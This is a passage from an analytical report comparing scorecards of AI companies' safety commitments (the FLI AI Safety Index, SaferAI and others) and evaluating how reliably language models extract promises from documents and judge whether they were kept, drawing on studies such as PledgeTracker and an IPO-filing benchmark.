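The gap is widest for governance, where companies could copy one another without new research. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Analysis is harder, and no company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Companies often used words such as "severe" instead of a measurable threshold.

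The study measures what the documents contain, so a company would lose points if its framework didn't mention its capable risk officer, and would do well if it wrote an excellent framework and ignored it. The researchers acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

The ranking could only include companies that had published a framework. Cohere came last, and Mistral AI doesn't appear because it hadn't published one. A reader who saw only the ranking might think Cohere had done worse than Mistral AI on the commitment they both made in Seoul.

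### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than promises. Its summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Many indicators concern what companies do, such as whether outside experts tested a model before its release, and others use safety benchmark scores. A few concern specific voluntary commitments, including the Seoul ones. Another indicator records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can decline to endorse that statement without breaking any promise.

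The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) replied. The staff organised the evidence into grading sheets for seven outside experts in AI and its governance, who each graded only the domains in their own field. The experts had a written scale for each domain; in governance, for example, a C means basic accountability mechanisms with limited clarity or inconsistent application. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit.

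Each letter grade has a value, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
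| Mistral AI | 0.33 | F |

The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but its results table and Axios both give a C. The C fits the other grades, because each company seems to get the highest grade its score reaches, and OpenAI's score is below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

The Future of Life Institute says it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company's grade therefore depends partly on how well it describes itself. The reviewers also had some evidence from other sources, such as lawsuits, news reports and benchmark results, which lowered several grades.

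For the safety-frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but had its own panel assign the scores. SaferAI publishes separate ratings, last updated in July 2026. Two organisations can therefore grade the same document differently even when they use much the same material.

### Anthropic and Meta on all four

| Scorecard | What it measures | Date of evidence | Anthropic | Meta |
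|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of steps towards the White House commitments | End of 2024 | 80% | 67% |
| The Midas Project | Whether the company fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and how well | February 2025 | B- | Did not fulfil every component |
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Content of the safety framework | 2025 | 34% | Below 34% |
| Future of Life Institute | Practices, policies and public positions | June 2026 | C+ | D+ |

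Anthropic's scores of 80% and 34% are compatible because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues scored the company on the White House commitments, which were fairly modest, and gave points for meeting what they considered a minimum standard of public accountability. SaferAI's researchers arrived at the lower score by comparing Anthropic's framework with what a regulator might expect of an airline.

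The two scorecards that cover Meta's record on child safety reached almost opposite conclusions. One gave Meta the point for its White House commitment because of its partnerships. In the other, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Meta a D- for current harms, and one reviewer called it "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding. Both judgments may be right, since the first is about whether Meta took a step to protect children and the second is about how children fared. The partnerships are the relevant evidence for tracking promises, though a parent would care more about the jury finding.

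The two grades for Anthropic's framework are harder to explain this way because both assessments used SaferAI's indicators. SaferAI's researchers gave it 34%, while the institute's panel gave it a B- for safety frameworks. Anthropic replaced its policy with a new version in the months between the assessments, which may explain part of the difference. The different scales probably matter more. SaferAI's percentage is a weighted sum in which every missing element lowers the total. A panellist reads the evidence and chooses a letter, and may be inclined to give a decent grade to the most detailed framework in the industry, even though the institute tells reviewers to use absolute standards.

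### Silence scored as failure

Scorers often find no evidence about a practice. Wang and colleagues recorded this as "No relevant evidence found" and gave zero, the same score they gave a company that clearly fell short. Adobe, for example, earned 11 of 30 points, or 37%. For ten of the 19 points it lost, the only justification given is that phrase. Excluding those ten would raise its score to 11 of 20, or 55%. Under the verdict rules described earlier, the ten would be "undetermined", showing readers that the researchers knew little about a third of Adobe's commitments.

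Silence is especially hard to interpret for the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that describing defences in detail may help attackers, so some of the eleven companies that scored zero may protect their weights well. The Future of Life Institute left such security investments out of its index because companies rarely disclose them. Scoring silence as failure can penalise companies with good security, but leaving the subject out means that companies with terrible security lose no points.

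Counting silence as failure is fair when a company promised to publish, as Mistral AI did in Seoul. Mistral may have had careful internal procedures in February 2025, but it had still broken that commitment because it had not published a framework. The same reasoning applies to the White House commitment on public reporting. Silence doesn't show that a company broke a promise to red-team, because it can do that without telling anyone.

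Scorers sometimes treat a lack of evidence as success instead. Anthropic got all four points for marking AI-generated audio and images because it had no models that produced them. Excluding those four indicators, its score would be 20 of 26, or 77%. Nine of the sixteen companies had no such models, which helps explain why this commitment had the highest average score of the eight, at 92%. A third category, "not applicable", would have avoided giving companies credit for commitments that didn't apply to them.

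The Future of Life Institute's reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing information. Some found "not much to evaluate" on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral AI, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation. All three companies got an F for governance. The institute's index also counts a reply to its survey as one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company that doesn't reply loses credit on that indicator and misses the chance to fill other gaps in the evidence.

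xAI had replied to every earlier survey but not to this one. Compared with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the winter edition, its grade for information sharing fell from a C to a D and its grade for governance from a D to an F. Some of that fall may reflect xAI's silence and some its conduct, but the published grades don't separate the two. Mistral AI did not reply either. After it came last, the company told the news agency AFP that the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports.

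### How weights change the order

Wang and colleagues weight all 30 indicators equally. Public reporting has seven indicators and the reporting of flaws by outsiders has two, so the former counts three and a half times as much. They may not have intended to rank the commitments by importance, but the number of indicators does it anyway. The study also contains averages that give each of the eight commitments equal weight, and these change the result for the leading companies:

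| Company | Equal weight for each indicator | Equal weight for each commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 85% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 77% |
| Google | 77% | 72% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 74% |

Weighting the scores by commitment instead of by indicator moves Microsoft ahead of Google and widens OpenAI's lead over Anthropic from three points to eight, although nothing about the companies has changed. Anthropic falls further behind because it scored zero on helping with society's greatest challenges, which makes up a tenth of the indicators but an eighth of the commitments.

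The AI Safety Index gives equal weight to its six domains, so the four indicators for existential safety together count as much as the ten for information sharing. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety. Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, and since a D+ is worth between 1.3 and 1.7, its other five domains average roughly 2.9, which would be a B-. Someone who only wants to know whether Anthropic does what it has promised could reasonably leave out most of the existential safety domain, but someone who thinks companies should have a credible plan for controlling superhuman AI will want to keep it.

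Readers can redo these calculations for the White House study because its researchers published every indicator score, but not for the domain grades in the AI Safety Index, where each reviewer chose the weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

### Dates and reviewers

Some score changes are too small to be much evidence about a company's conduct, even when they change its grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter 2025 edition of the index to a C in summer 2026, but its score only went from 2.31 to 2.28. Anthropic's score went from 2.67 to 2.66, and it kept its C+. One reviewer could have caused either change by choosing a slightly different grade in a single domain.

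Ranks can mislead in the same way. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But in winter xAI led Meta by only 0.07 points (1.17 to 1.10). By summer Meta led by 0.67 points, which is much more likely to reflect a real difference. In the meantime, the institute also changed the criteria slightly, adding two indicators to the current-harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use, and a new member joined the panel.

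Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B- in the same edition in which reviewers criticised the company for weakening its pledge to pause development. The new policy was more detailed in other respects, and a domain grade can rise when added detail outweighs weaker commitments.

Scorers' own views may also affect the scores. The Future of Life Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said when it released the summer grades that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios. This is no reason to dismiss the grades, especially since reviewers assigned them. But the institute chose those reviewers and the indicators, and another organisation might not have given existential safety a sixth of the total.

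## How reliably can language models find the promises in a text?

The researchers who made these scorecards read the companies' documents themselves, which limits how many documents they can cover and how often they can repeat the work. A language model can read hundreds of pages in minutes, but the low F1 scores that Kannan and colleagues reported suggest that models are still poor at finding statements in long documents. Models do much better when they are given a passage and asked what kind of statement it contains.

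### How an extraction pipeline works

Kannan and colleagues built their pipeline for the documents that companies file before an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public. It looks for statements about a company's plans, expectations, targets and continuing practices. The researchers call all of these "claims", though most are commitments or forecasts. The work has five steps:

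1. Software splits the document into numbered, sentence-like units and stores the position of each one.
2. A language model reads the units alongside a written definition of what to look for. It returns only the numbers of the units that qualify, and software copies the wording from the original.
3. Consecutive units that form one statement become a single entry. If one sentence contains several commitments, the pipeline keeps the sentence whole.
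4. In a separate request, a model labels the subject of each entry, such as finance or governance. A tracker of AI developers could use this step to separate commitments from claims and forecasts.
5. A model rates how easily someone could check the statement against later evidence.

Merging or dividing promises can change the verdict on whether they were kept. Suppose a developer promises in one sentence to test every model before release and to publish the results within 30 days, then runs the tests but publishes nothing. A single entry would be marked as partly kept. Two entries are more informative because they show that the developer kept the promise to test and broke the promise to publish. A tracker of commitments should therefore divide such sentences, although this pipeline doesn't.

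The fifth step sorts statements into the three tiers introduced earlier: directly verifiable statements, indirectly verifiable ones, which lack a precise benchmark, and aspirations. Human annotators put 28.2% of 1,000 statements in the first tier, 57.1% in the second and 14.7% in the third. A statement that contains a number still doesn't belong in the first tier unless later documents can confirm or refute it. Kannan and colleagues published no scores for how well models assign the tiers, so their work doesn't show whether this step is reliable.

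### The test on 50 IPO filings

Three annotators independently marked statements in each of 50 filings from 2011 to 2025. Two annotators' passages counted as the same statement if the overlap was at least half of the text the two passages covered together. The researchers kept the 5,066 statements that at least two annotators had marked, about 101 per filing.

These 101 statements make up less than 2% of the documents' text. An average filing has about 208,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), while an average statement has 37.

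Kannan and colleagues tested ten models. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of them. The last column shows how often each model chose the right subject, from five options, for a statement that the annotators had already marked.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Subject labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 65.6 | 27.6 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.4 | 82.9 | 27.4 | 75.4 |
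| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 72.9 | 25.3 | 76.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 10.1 | 80.8 | 17.9 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.4 | 54.0 | 17.4 | 71.9 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 9.3 | 59.9 | 16.1 | 67.5 |

No model reached 18% precision or an F1 above 27.6. Labelling statements by subject went much better. GPT-6 Luna chose the right subject for about 77% of statements, while always choosing the most common subject, finance and growth, would have been right for 42%.

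On an average filing, Claude Haiku 4.5 would find about 66 of the 101 statements and miss 35. Only 17.48% of the passages it returns are correct, so it would return roughly 380 passages (66 / 0.1748), and more than 310 of them would be wrong.

The results can still be useful if a person checks them. If the 380 passages are about as long as the ones the annotators marked, a reviewer would need to read some 14,000 tokens, about 7% of the filing. The 35 missed statements are a bigger problem, because finding them means reading the other 93%. Gemma 4 31B may therefore be the better choice for a tracker, despite its slightly lower F1. It would find about 84 of the 101 statements, though a reviewer would have some 130 more passages to check.

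### Why models miss statements about governance

Recall depends heavily on the subject. Nine of the ten models did worst on a category that covers governance, leadership, compliance and company culture. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 40% of these statements, compared with 75% of those about market opportunities. Gemma 4 31B found 58% and 92%, and GPT-6 Luna found 45% and 80%. An average filing contains nine statements about governance and culture, so Claude Haiku 4.5 would miss about five of them.

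This is a problem for anyone tracking AI developers, because governance statements are the part of an IPO filing most like the commitments in a safety framework. Promises to appoint a risk officer, commission an audit or protect whistleblowers would all count as governance statements.

The models recognised such statements much more easily when given them than when they had to find them in a text. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored an F1 of 65.6 for labelling statements about governance and culture, nearly the same as its 66.7 for market opportunities. One plausible explanation for this gap between finding and recognising is that many governance statements describe continuing practices in the present tense. In the study's example, a company continues to believe in paying executives partly in shares. Under the instructions, models had to include commitments to continuing practices but skip plain descriptions,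 routine legal text and anything they were unsure about.

Safety frameworks contain many sentences that could be read as either descriptions or promises. For example, "Our safety team reviews each model before release" could describe current practice or promise to continue it. Kannan and colleagues did not test whether such wording caused the low recall. A tracker could still run a separate search for governance statements and tell the model to include doubtful cases.

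### Eight kinds of error

The study sorts the models' mistakes into eight types, which are not equally harmful.

| Error | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent criteria | Gemma 4 31B returned a statistic about past customers, which its instructions arguably allowed but the annotators had not marked |
| Omitted statement | GPT-6 Luna missed a board's goal of developing senior leaders and planning their succession |
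| Incomplete statement | GPT-6 Luna left out a company's targets, a 35% margin and sales of $2,900 per square foot |
| Merged statements | GPT-6 Luna joined a forecast about competition to one about advertising |
| Discontinuous statement | GPT-6 Luna joined two fragments from different places |
| Different granularity | Gemma 4 31B split one marked passage about sales staff and spending into two |
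| Wrong category | GPT-6 Luna labelled a plan to reach more creators as product development, not market expansion |
| Truncated output | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B reached its output limit in the middle of a list |

The most worrying error is the discontinuous statement, which joins separate pieces of the source. GPT-6 Luna skipped six units of text and produced "Our Compensation Committee will executive officers going forward", which the company never wrote. Copying the source's wording did not prevent the error, because both halves were in the source. A tracker can catch it by checking that the whole passage appears unbroken in the document.

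The incomplete statement shows that the scoring was sometimes too generous. GPT-6 Luna's passage overlapped enough with the annotators' version to count as correct, even though it lacked the two numbers that would have made the statement easy to check. By contrast, splitting a passage in two lowers a model's precision because only one half can match, even though a tracker might prefer the split version.

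### How far the result carries over

The test probably understates how well the models would do in practice, partly because some statements are repeated in the filings. The 5,066 statements have only 4,029 distinct wordings, and a passage returned by a model had to overlap with a marked passage in the same place. A model that found a promise once but missed its repetition would score lower on recall, although a tracker has to record the promise only once.

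Some of the "wrong" passages may also be statements that the annotators overlooked. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) compared a model's labels with a human annotator's on 474 mentions of AI in companies' annual reports. Recall was between 0.91 and 0.97 and precision was lower, but many of the model's extra labels were valid. The model's output was considered when the final reference labels were set, which probably raised the model's scores. Nobody has published a similar recheck of the passages in the IPO study, so its true precision could be well above 18%.

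The length of the text matters too. All but two of the 50 filings were longer than 128,000 tokens, whereas safety frameworks usually run to tens of pages. On tweets, *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) reports a precision of 0.87 to 0.89, based on human annotators judging directly whether each tweet expressed the extracted claim. A well-defined target also helps. *Scope3Trace* (2026) found that GPT-4o extracted greenhouse gas figures from sustainability reports with an F1 of about 0.84, and that simple rules did slightly better, at 0.86. A commitment is harder to define than an emissions figure, so these scores are an optimistic guide to what a tracker could achieve.

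The ten models did not include the strongest ones available when the study came out in November 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with those yet. Stronger models would probably omit fewer statements and cut fewer of them short, but only a clearer definition can fix the errors that come from inconsistent criteria.

### Promises in sustainability reports

An easier version of the task is to give a model a passage and ask whether it contains a promise. Seki, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Promise*, did this with companies' reports on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Their dataset has 3,010 passages in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For each one, a model has to decide:

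- whether the passage contains a promise;
- whether it contains evidence that the company is acting on the promise;
- whether that evidence is clear, unclear or misleading;
- when a reader should check the result (within two years, in two to five years, later, or "other").

GPT-4o detected promises with an F1 score of 0.84 in English, 0.82 in French, 0.85 in Korean, 0.67 in Japanese and 0.52 in Chinese. When the researchers gave it the six most similar labelled passages as examples, promise detection changed little, but the timing answers improved in every language, for instance from 0.64 to 0.69 in English.

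In a follow-up on the Chinese reports, Seki and colleagues asked GPT-4o to copy out the promise itself. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much wording two texts share in the same order. The score was 0.01 with plain text, 0.10 with labelled examples, and 0.24 with both examples and page images. The images probably helped because these reports contain many charts and tables. ROUGE-L and F1 are not directly comparable, but extracting the promise was much harder than detecting that a passage contained one.

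*SemEval-2025 Task 6* (Chen, Seki and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that used the same dataset. Ten teams shared results. For each language, the table shows the best score for promise detection and the share of passages that contained a promise.

| Language | Passages with a promise | Best score for detecting promises |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 90% | 0.93 |
| Korean | 78% | 0.84 |
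| French | 76% | 0.83 |
| English | 76% | 0.82 |
| Chinese | 42% | 0.68 |

The team QM-AI had the best score in all five languages, with a system that combined several versions of BERT, a type of language model much older and smaller than GPT-4o. But its scores for timing were poor. The best timing scores by any team were 0.58 in English and 0.54 in French, so the models often failed to identify when a promise fell due.

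The high scores depend partly on how annotators chose the passages. In four of the languages, they concentrated on sections where promises were likely, so a program that labelled every passage a promise would have been right at least three times in four. In Chinese, they labelled every page, which is closer to what a tracker has to do. QM-AI found only half of the Chinese pages that contained a promise, with a precision of 0.79.

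### How definitions and settings change the result

Newer models have not solved the easier task either. *ESGPT* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tested 35 models on ESG passages, some of which came from the competition. GPT-5.1 answered 68% of the questions about commitments correctly. The best model, a much smaller one that the researchers had trained on ESG material, scored 73%. These figures don't measure promise detection alone, because the commitment category also includes questions about climate targets and about how specific a passage is.

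Two of Lee and Kim's examples are useful for anyone designing a tracker. In the first, a company describes how it trains and tests staff in jobs that affect safety. The dataset counts principles and strategies as promises, so its reference answer is that the passage contains a commitment. GPT-5.1 answered that it does not. If a commitment has to bind its maker to future action, GPT-5.1 was right, because the passage is a claim about current practice. In the second example, a company quotes a United Nations report on what the world must do to limit warming, and every model in the comparison wrongly treated this as a climate commitment. A tracker that did the same would record a promise that the company never made.

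The rules for counting a model's answers can matter as much as the choice of model. Gun (2026), in *From Prompt to Variable*, had several models look for economic shocks in companies' annual reports, then counted the same stored answers under different rules. With one model, the share of 8,987 filings that mentioned a current or past shock was 34% under the narrowest rule and 89% under the broadest. The rules differed in which sections of the filings they counted and whether they included a catch-all label.

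Another rule discarded good answers along with bad ones. For the chipmaker Skyworks, four of 32 quotations about risk factors failed an automatic check, so the pipeline rejected the model's entire response, including passing answers about shocks. When each part was accepted or rejected separately, all four models had usable answers for 99% of risk sections, up from 78%. Answers could still pass the checks and be wrong. Two other language models audited a sample of the records and judged that only 25% to 44% fully met the definition, though no human checked those judgments.

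The results also depend on which model is used. *FinGREAT* (2026) had models find passages about financial relationships in the same filings. Phi 4, an open-weight model, returned about three times as many passages as the reference model, and only 12% of the passages found by either model were found by both. If a tracker switches models between two editions, a developer may seem to have made new promises when it has published nothing new. The tracker should run the new model on the old documents before comparing the editions.

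### Promises in AI developers' own documents

There seems to be no published test of how well models extract commitments from AI developers' documents. The closest is *ES-Trace* (2026), in which a language model graded, on a scale of 0 to 5, how much the makers of code-writing models disclose about ethical sourcing. On 80 items, the model gave the same score as a human annotator 69% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 79% of the time. This is encouraging for grading, but the model did not have to find and copy out commitments.

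People use language models to extract promises even without a test of how reliably the models do it. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) used Llama 3.3 to compare promises in Greek ministers' speeches with the laws parliament passed, and left expert validation for later. A tracker of AI developers could validate its model with modest effort. Two people could mark every commitment in a few safety frameworks, and the tracker could publish its model's precision and recall against their list.

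Such a test would have to handle commitments split between separate passages, which are rare in IPO filings. Many safety commitments take the form that the AI policy researcher Holden Karnofsky called "if-then". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that, in this form, if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place. A framework may define the capability in one chapter and promise the safeguard in another. The IPO pipeline accepts only unbroken passages, so it would return either half of such a commitment or two unlinked entries. A tracker should store both passages and link them.

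Once a tracker has found a commitment, the three tiers give a first idea of how much work it will take to check. They can be applied to three statements from safety frameworks:

| Statement | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, in its draft of February 2025, planned to release an updated policy within three months | Directly verifiable | Anyone can compare the deadline with the publication date |
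| OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" biological capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk | Indirectly verifiable | The release is public, but "sufficiently" needs a judgment |
| xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" | Aspirational at most | xAI could do nothing and still be consistent with the wording |

A strict extraction step would leave out the third statement. Recording it with a note is probably more useful, because readers can then see that xAI mentions thresholds in its framework but doesn't promise to apply them.

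Even a clearly worded commitment may be impossible to check. Meta's promise that it "will stop development" of a model whose critical risks it cannot mitigate describes a definite action, but that action would happen inside the company. Outsiders would probably learn of it only if Meta announced it or an employee leaked the news. For most of the IPO statements, by contrast, annotators could consult the annual reports that listed companies have to file.

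## How well can software judge whether a promise was kept?

Software can already do much of the searching needed to compare a commitment with what the developer did, but published tests suggest that it is still poor at judging whether the commitment was kept. Nobody seems to have tested it on AI developers' commitments, so most of the evidence comes from election promises and company filings.

### Evidence that arrives later

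Ordinary fact-checking deals with statements about the past or present, so the evidence usually exists before the checker starts work, and the verdict rarely changes unless somebody made a mistake. Evidence about whether a promise was kept appears after the promise is made, often in pieces. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PledgeTracker*, give the example of a promise to build 100 new schools in the UK by 2027. One article might report 50 schools in England, and a second might report 30 schools by 2025. Neither article is enough to show whether the promise was kept, and the two might count some of the same schools.

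The verdict on a promise can also improve or worsen over time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tracked the Labour government's promises since November 2024. Its *Broken promises?* (2025) listed the promise to stop housing asylum seekers in hotels among those that appeared off track, but by late 2026 its *Government Tracker* rated it "in progress". The verdict on the promise not to raise taxes on working people worsened from "unclear or disputed" in September 2025 to "not kept" two months later.

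Language models have trouble even with ordinary fact-checking. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 now-old models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had already rated. Without search, standard models had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, and web search helped only moderately. Giving GPT-4o summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised its score to as high as 0.90. But those summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so the model mainly had to pick the right article and copy the answer, which a tracker can't do for a new promise that has no such article.

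### How PledgeTracker works

Researchers at the University of Cambridge, Queen Mary University of London and Full Fact built PledgeTracker to collect evidence about political promises. The user enters a promise, who made it and when, and the period to search. The system returns a timeline of dated events with links to the sources, and a fact-checker then judges whether the promise was kept.

The retrieval module first searches the web for the speaker, promise and date together, such as "Labour: We will ban trail hunting (04-Jul-2024)", and for key phrases like "trail hunting". A small language model then writes imaginary documents that would count as evidence, and the system looks for similar sentences in the real pages it has found. The model uses the best of these sentences to write questions for a second round of searching. One question was whether Labour planned a central system for reporting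 animal welfare offences. Searching this way can find an announcement that affects a promise without mentioning it.

The timeline module uses GPT-4o to list the relevant events in each page with their dates. If an article from 8 July 2024 describes something that happened "two days ago", the module dates the event 6 July. It also converts vaguer dates to a specific day, so "Autumn 2023" becomes 1 September 2023. This helps with sorting events, but a tracker shouldn't compare such a date with a deadline.

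The filter module removes events that are about the right subject but don't show progress or a setback. For example, critics calling trail hunting a "smokescreen" for illegal fox hunting does not show whether a ban is closer. Fact-checkers labelled 1,559 events from 50 promises and found 27% of them useful. The module gives GPT-4o up to 50 of these events as examples for judging each new one. In a test on labelled events, the module kept 84% of the useful ones, but about half of everything it kept was not useful.

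### The trial with fact-checkers

From 12 June to 8 September 2025, the researchers ran the full system on 68 Labour promises, searching the previous seven days each time. Two Full Fact fact-checkers judged 513 events, including those the filter had rejected, and found 152 useful. The filter had a precision of 0.764 and a recall of 0.553, which gives approximately these counts:

| | Useful | Not useful | Total |
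|---|---|---|---|
| Filter kept | 84 | 26 | 110 |
| Filter rejected | 68 | 335 | 403 |
| Total | 152 | 361 | 513 |

The filter cut the number of events to read from 513 to 110, but it removed 68 useful ones. The true number of missed events is probably higher, because the fact-checkers could judge only what the search had found. A missed event can leave a verdict wrong for months, so a tracker might do better to rank the events by the model's confidence, which PledgeTracker records, and let people decide how far down the list to read.

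The system found things that the fact-checkers might have overlooked, such as a little-reported High Court ruling against families who had challenged the tax on private school fees. The ruling didn't change the verdict on that promise, but Full Fact's page had still described the case as continuing. But the fact-checkers noticed that some event descriptions didn't match their sources. Both fact-checkers are co-authors of the paper, so an independent trial would be useful.

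The researchers also compared PledgeTracker with two tools that fact-checkers already use, on 13 of the searches. The fact-checkers judged whether each web page contained useful evidence:

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Useful pages that only this tool found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PledgeTracker | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 36 |
| Google Search | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 5 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 |

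GPT-4o returned 61 pages, only one of which came from the right period. The comparison somewhat favours PledgeTracker, because the researchers chose searches for which the fact-checkers had already found at least one useful event in PledgeTracker's results.

GPT-4o is also an old model now, and newer ones seem much better at respecting dates. *DelistBench* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked five newer models whether a company's removal from a stock exchange had been formally announced by the end of 2020. In a third of the 1,200 cases the announcement came later, so a model that ignored the cutoff would get them wrong. With web search, the models answered 92% to 97% of all cases correctly. Some of this was memory, since one model got 95% without searching.

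The models were much worse at dating the announcements, giving the exact date for only 36.5% to 46% of those made by the cutoff. Software can therefore probably answer a narrow question, such as whether Mistral AI has published a safety framework, but if the promise had a deadline, a person should still check the publication date, because a few days can change the verdict.

### Verdicts on 1,000 IPO statements

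Kannan and colleagues also tested whether software can give the verdict, which PledgeTracker does not do. They used 1,000 of the statements from the IPO filings they studied. For each statement, software gathered passages from the company's later annual reports and from the web, then gave a model up to eight of them. The model chose one of the five verdicts, explained its choice and quoted its evidence.

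The best of the eight models, Gemma 4 31B, matched the human verdict on 44.1% of the statements, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, on 18.1%. A program that always answered "kept" would have scored 36.9%, which is better than two of the models and the same as one other.

Missing answers explain some of the low scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a valid verdict on only 67% of the statements, mostly because of malformed output. It was right on 52.4% of the statements it did judge, the highest figure for any model.

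The models also made different mistakes. The table shows the percentage of statements that received each verdict:

| Judge | Kept | Partly kept | Broken | Abandoned | Undetermined | No valid verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 36.9 | 29.6 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 29.7 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 25.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.8 | 24.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 40.4 | 13.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5 | 10.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 17.5 | 33.0 |
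| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 46.6 | 8.9 | 0 | 2.0 | 38.0 |

The models made different kinds of errors, so a correction that improved one model's verdicts would make another's worse. Gemma 4 31B judged promises too favorably, while GPT-6 Luna tended to avoid definite verdicts. GPT-6 Luna judged only two promises broken, so it missed at least 29 of the 31 broken promises that the annotators had identified. Llama 3.1 8B judged 89 broken, so at least 58 of those verdicts were wrong.

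A model can count about the right number of kept promises and still misjudge many individual ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated almost exactly as many promises "kept" as the human annotators did, but its overall accuracy was only 35.1%. To validate a model, a tracker has to compare the model's verdict on each promise with a human verdict.

These figures probably understate what software can do now. The models were small or ran without extended reasoning, and by default the pipeline used only two annual reports per company, about two years apart, so it could easily miss a promise that the company kept in the fifth year after making it. Kannan and colleagues don't report how often two people would agree on a verdict, so nobody knows how high a very good model could score.

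### Real quotations that don't support the verdict

The IPO pipeline checks that every quotation appears word for word in the cited passage. This catches invented quotations, but it doesn't test whether a real quotation supports the verdict. Suppose a developer promises to publish its outside testers' findings, and a later report mentions that outside testers examined the model. The judging model could quote that sentence accurately and rate the promise as kept, even though the sentence doesn't show that anyone published the findings.

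A second model can check the evidence that a model cites. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol audit the web pages that the five models had cited in 150 of their cases. When a model answered that an announcement had happened, its evidence passed the audit 52.8% of the time and failed 7.9% of the time. In the remaining cases, the auditor couldn't tell. Human analysts gave the same rating as the auditor for 156 of 200 sets of evidence, and most of the disagreements were over whether there was enough evidence to judge. An automatic audit is therefore useful for finding weak evidence, but somebody should open the source before a tracker accuses a developer of breaking a promise.

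### Rules for hard cases

Two careful people can read the same evidence and reach different verdicts if they follow different rules. The table compares the rules from the IPO study with two sets published by Full Fact. The first is in *The Future of Promise Tracking* (2017), written by the founders of GovTracker, an earlier British promise tracker. The second is in *Government Tracker FAQs*, which explains Full Fact's current system.

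| Hard case | Kannan and colleagues | Full Fact, 2017 | Full Fact, current |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence either way | Undetermined | No evidence | Unclear or disputed |
| Deadline still ahead | Undetermined, or partly kept if there are results | In progress, or no evidence | On track, in progress, off track, or wait and see |
| Only part delivered | Partly kept | Not complete; no separate status | No separate status |
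| Dropped before the deadline | Abandoned | Broken | Not kept |

The 2017 report counts a promise as broken only if the government confirms that it won't carry it out or acts in a way that conflicts with it, so a lack of evidence isn't enough. In September 2017, the Labour Party said the Conservatives had broken their promise to cap energy prices for 17 million households, because there was no sign of a general cap. A week later, Prime Minister Theresa May announced a bill to introduce one. GovTracker had found no evidence of progress on 18% of the promises it followed, so counting a lack of evidence as a broken promise would have produced many more accusations like Labour's. Promises to publish something are the exception, because the absence of the document, as with Mistral AI's framework, is itself evidence that the promise wasn't kept.

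Full Fact's current system gives readers more information about unfinished promises, but its "on track" and "off track" ratings are partly forecasts. These ratings are reasonable for a government that publishes monthly statistics. An AI developer's internal preparations are much harder to see, so a tracker would usually do better to mark an unfinished promise as undetermined and show its deadline.

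Some promises have no end point. The 2017 report gives the example of a promise to keep the National Health Service free at the point of use, which it counts as complete for as long as the service remains free. A promise to test every new model before release is similar, so a tracker has to assess it again at each release.

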